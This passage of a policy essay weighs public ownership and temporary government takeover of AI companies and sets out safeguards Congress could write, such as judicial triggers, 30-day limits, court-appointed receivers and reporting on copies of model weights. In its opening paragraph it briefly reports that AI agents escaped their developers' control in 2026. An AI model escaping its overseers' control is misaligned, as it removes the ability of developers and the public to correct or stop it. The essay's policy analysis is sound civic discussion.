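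Thierer says supporters of nationalization share the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets, but someone could accept that premise and still reject a government takeover. The deeper disagreement is whether a government that controlled AI would answer to the public better than private owners do. Schneier and Sanders expect democratic oversight, and Ackerman wants "the people" to win. Thierer expects officials to play favorites, and Rozenshtein's argument suggests that a president with powerful AI would be harder to check. Both sides gained evidence in 2026, when AI agents escaped their developers' control and officials tried to punish a company for refusing their terms.

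### Public ownership without presidential control

People can support public ownership of AI companies without wanting the president to run them, because the government can own an enterprise that someone else operates. The government owns the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, for example, but a contractor manages the site and employs the scientists. The president cannot fire those scientists directly, although the energy secretary controls the contract.

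A public board offers limited protection against presidential control. In 2025 President Trump fired three directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, leaving its board without enough members to conduct normal business. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would find it difficult to protect the members of a powerful AI commission from being fired. It could instead give the public nonvoting shares, or spread ownership among states and universities.

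A president can also control companies the government does not own. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, written by people who distrust technology billionaires, would still let a president fire the head of its new department and so influence which models received approval. He could also prolong the pause by leaving jobs in the department unfilled, because the pause would end only when the department was fully staffed.

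### Safeguards Congress could write

A law that allowed temporary takeovers could limit the president in several ways.

| Safeguard | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | President declares a threat | Listed events, with evidence a judge can examine |
| Time limit | President decides when to leave | Control ends after 30 days unless Congress extends it |
| Operator | Official the president can fire | Manager whom a court appoints and supervises |
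| Reporting | Report to Congress with no deadline | Report within 48 hours, listing every copy of the weights |
| Court review | Ordinary lawsuit during the takeover | Court approval before copying, or within days in an emergency |

A trigger needs both a clear event and a judge who can check it. The AI Kill Switch Act defines events such as deaths and economic damage fairly clearly. But judges might defer to the president, as they did over the telephones in 1919, unless the statute told them to review the evidence. A trigger can also be too narrow. If officials must wait for ten deaths, they may be unable to act on good evidence that an attack will happen tomorrow. Congress could allow a shorter intervention when danger is imminent and longer control only after an actual incident.

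An automatic end date would avoid the problem with national emergencies, which a president can renew every year unless Congress overcomes a veto. The government would have to persuade Congress to extend its control. That is possible in a real crisis, as Britain's Parliament showed when it passed its first steel law in one day. Without a firm date, temporary control can become routine. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac came under federal control in September 2008 and were still under it 17 years later.

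Federal judges already appoint receivers, outside managers who run troubled businesses and report to the court. A receiver could keep an AI company's safety team working and refuse requests unrelated to the emergency. The president would object, with some justification, that a court appointee should not make military decisions. Congress could partly address that objection by limiting the receiver to running the company and leaving military operations to the armed forces.

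Reports to Congress would be most useful if they covered copies of a model's weights as well as officials' decisions. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress after a shutdown order but sets no deadline. For a seizure, Congress could require officials to record who copied the weights, where each copy went and when it was deleted. Officials could still leave out a secret copy, but investigators could then pursue the false report as a crime.

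The timing of court review matters most for a model's weights. If a seizure were limited to 30 days, the company would then get its offices and data centers back, but officials can copy the weights in half an hour. Under surveillance law, the attorney general can start monitoring a suspected foreign agent at once in an emergency but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, officials generally may not use what they collected. Congress could adopt a similar rule for AI, letting officials disconnect a dangerous system immediately but requiring a judge's approval before they copied it. If copying could not wait, a neutral custodian could hold the copy until the judge ruled.
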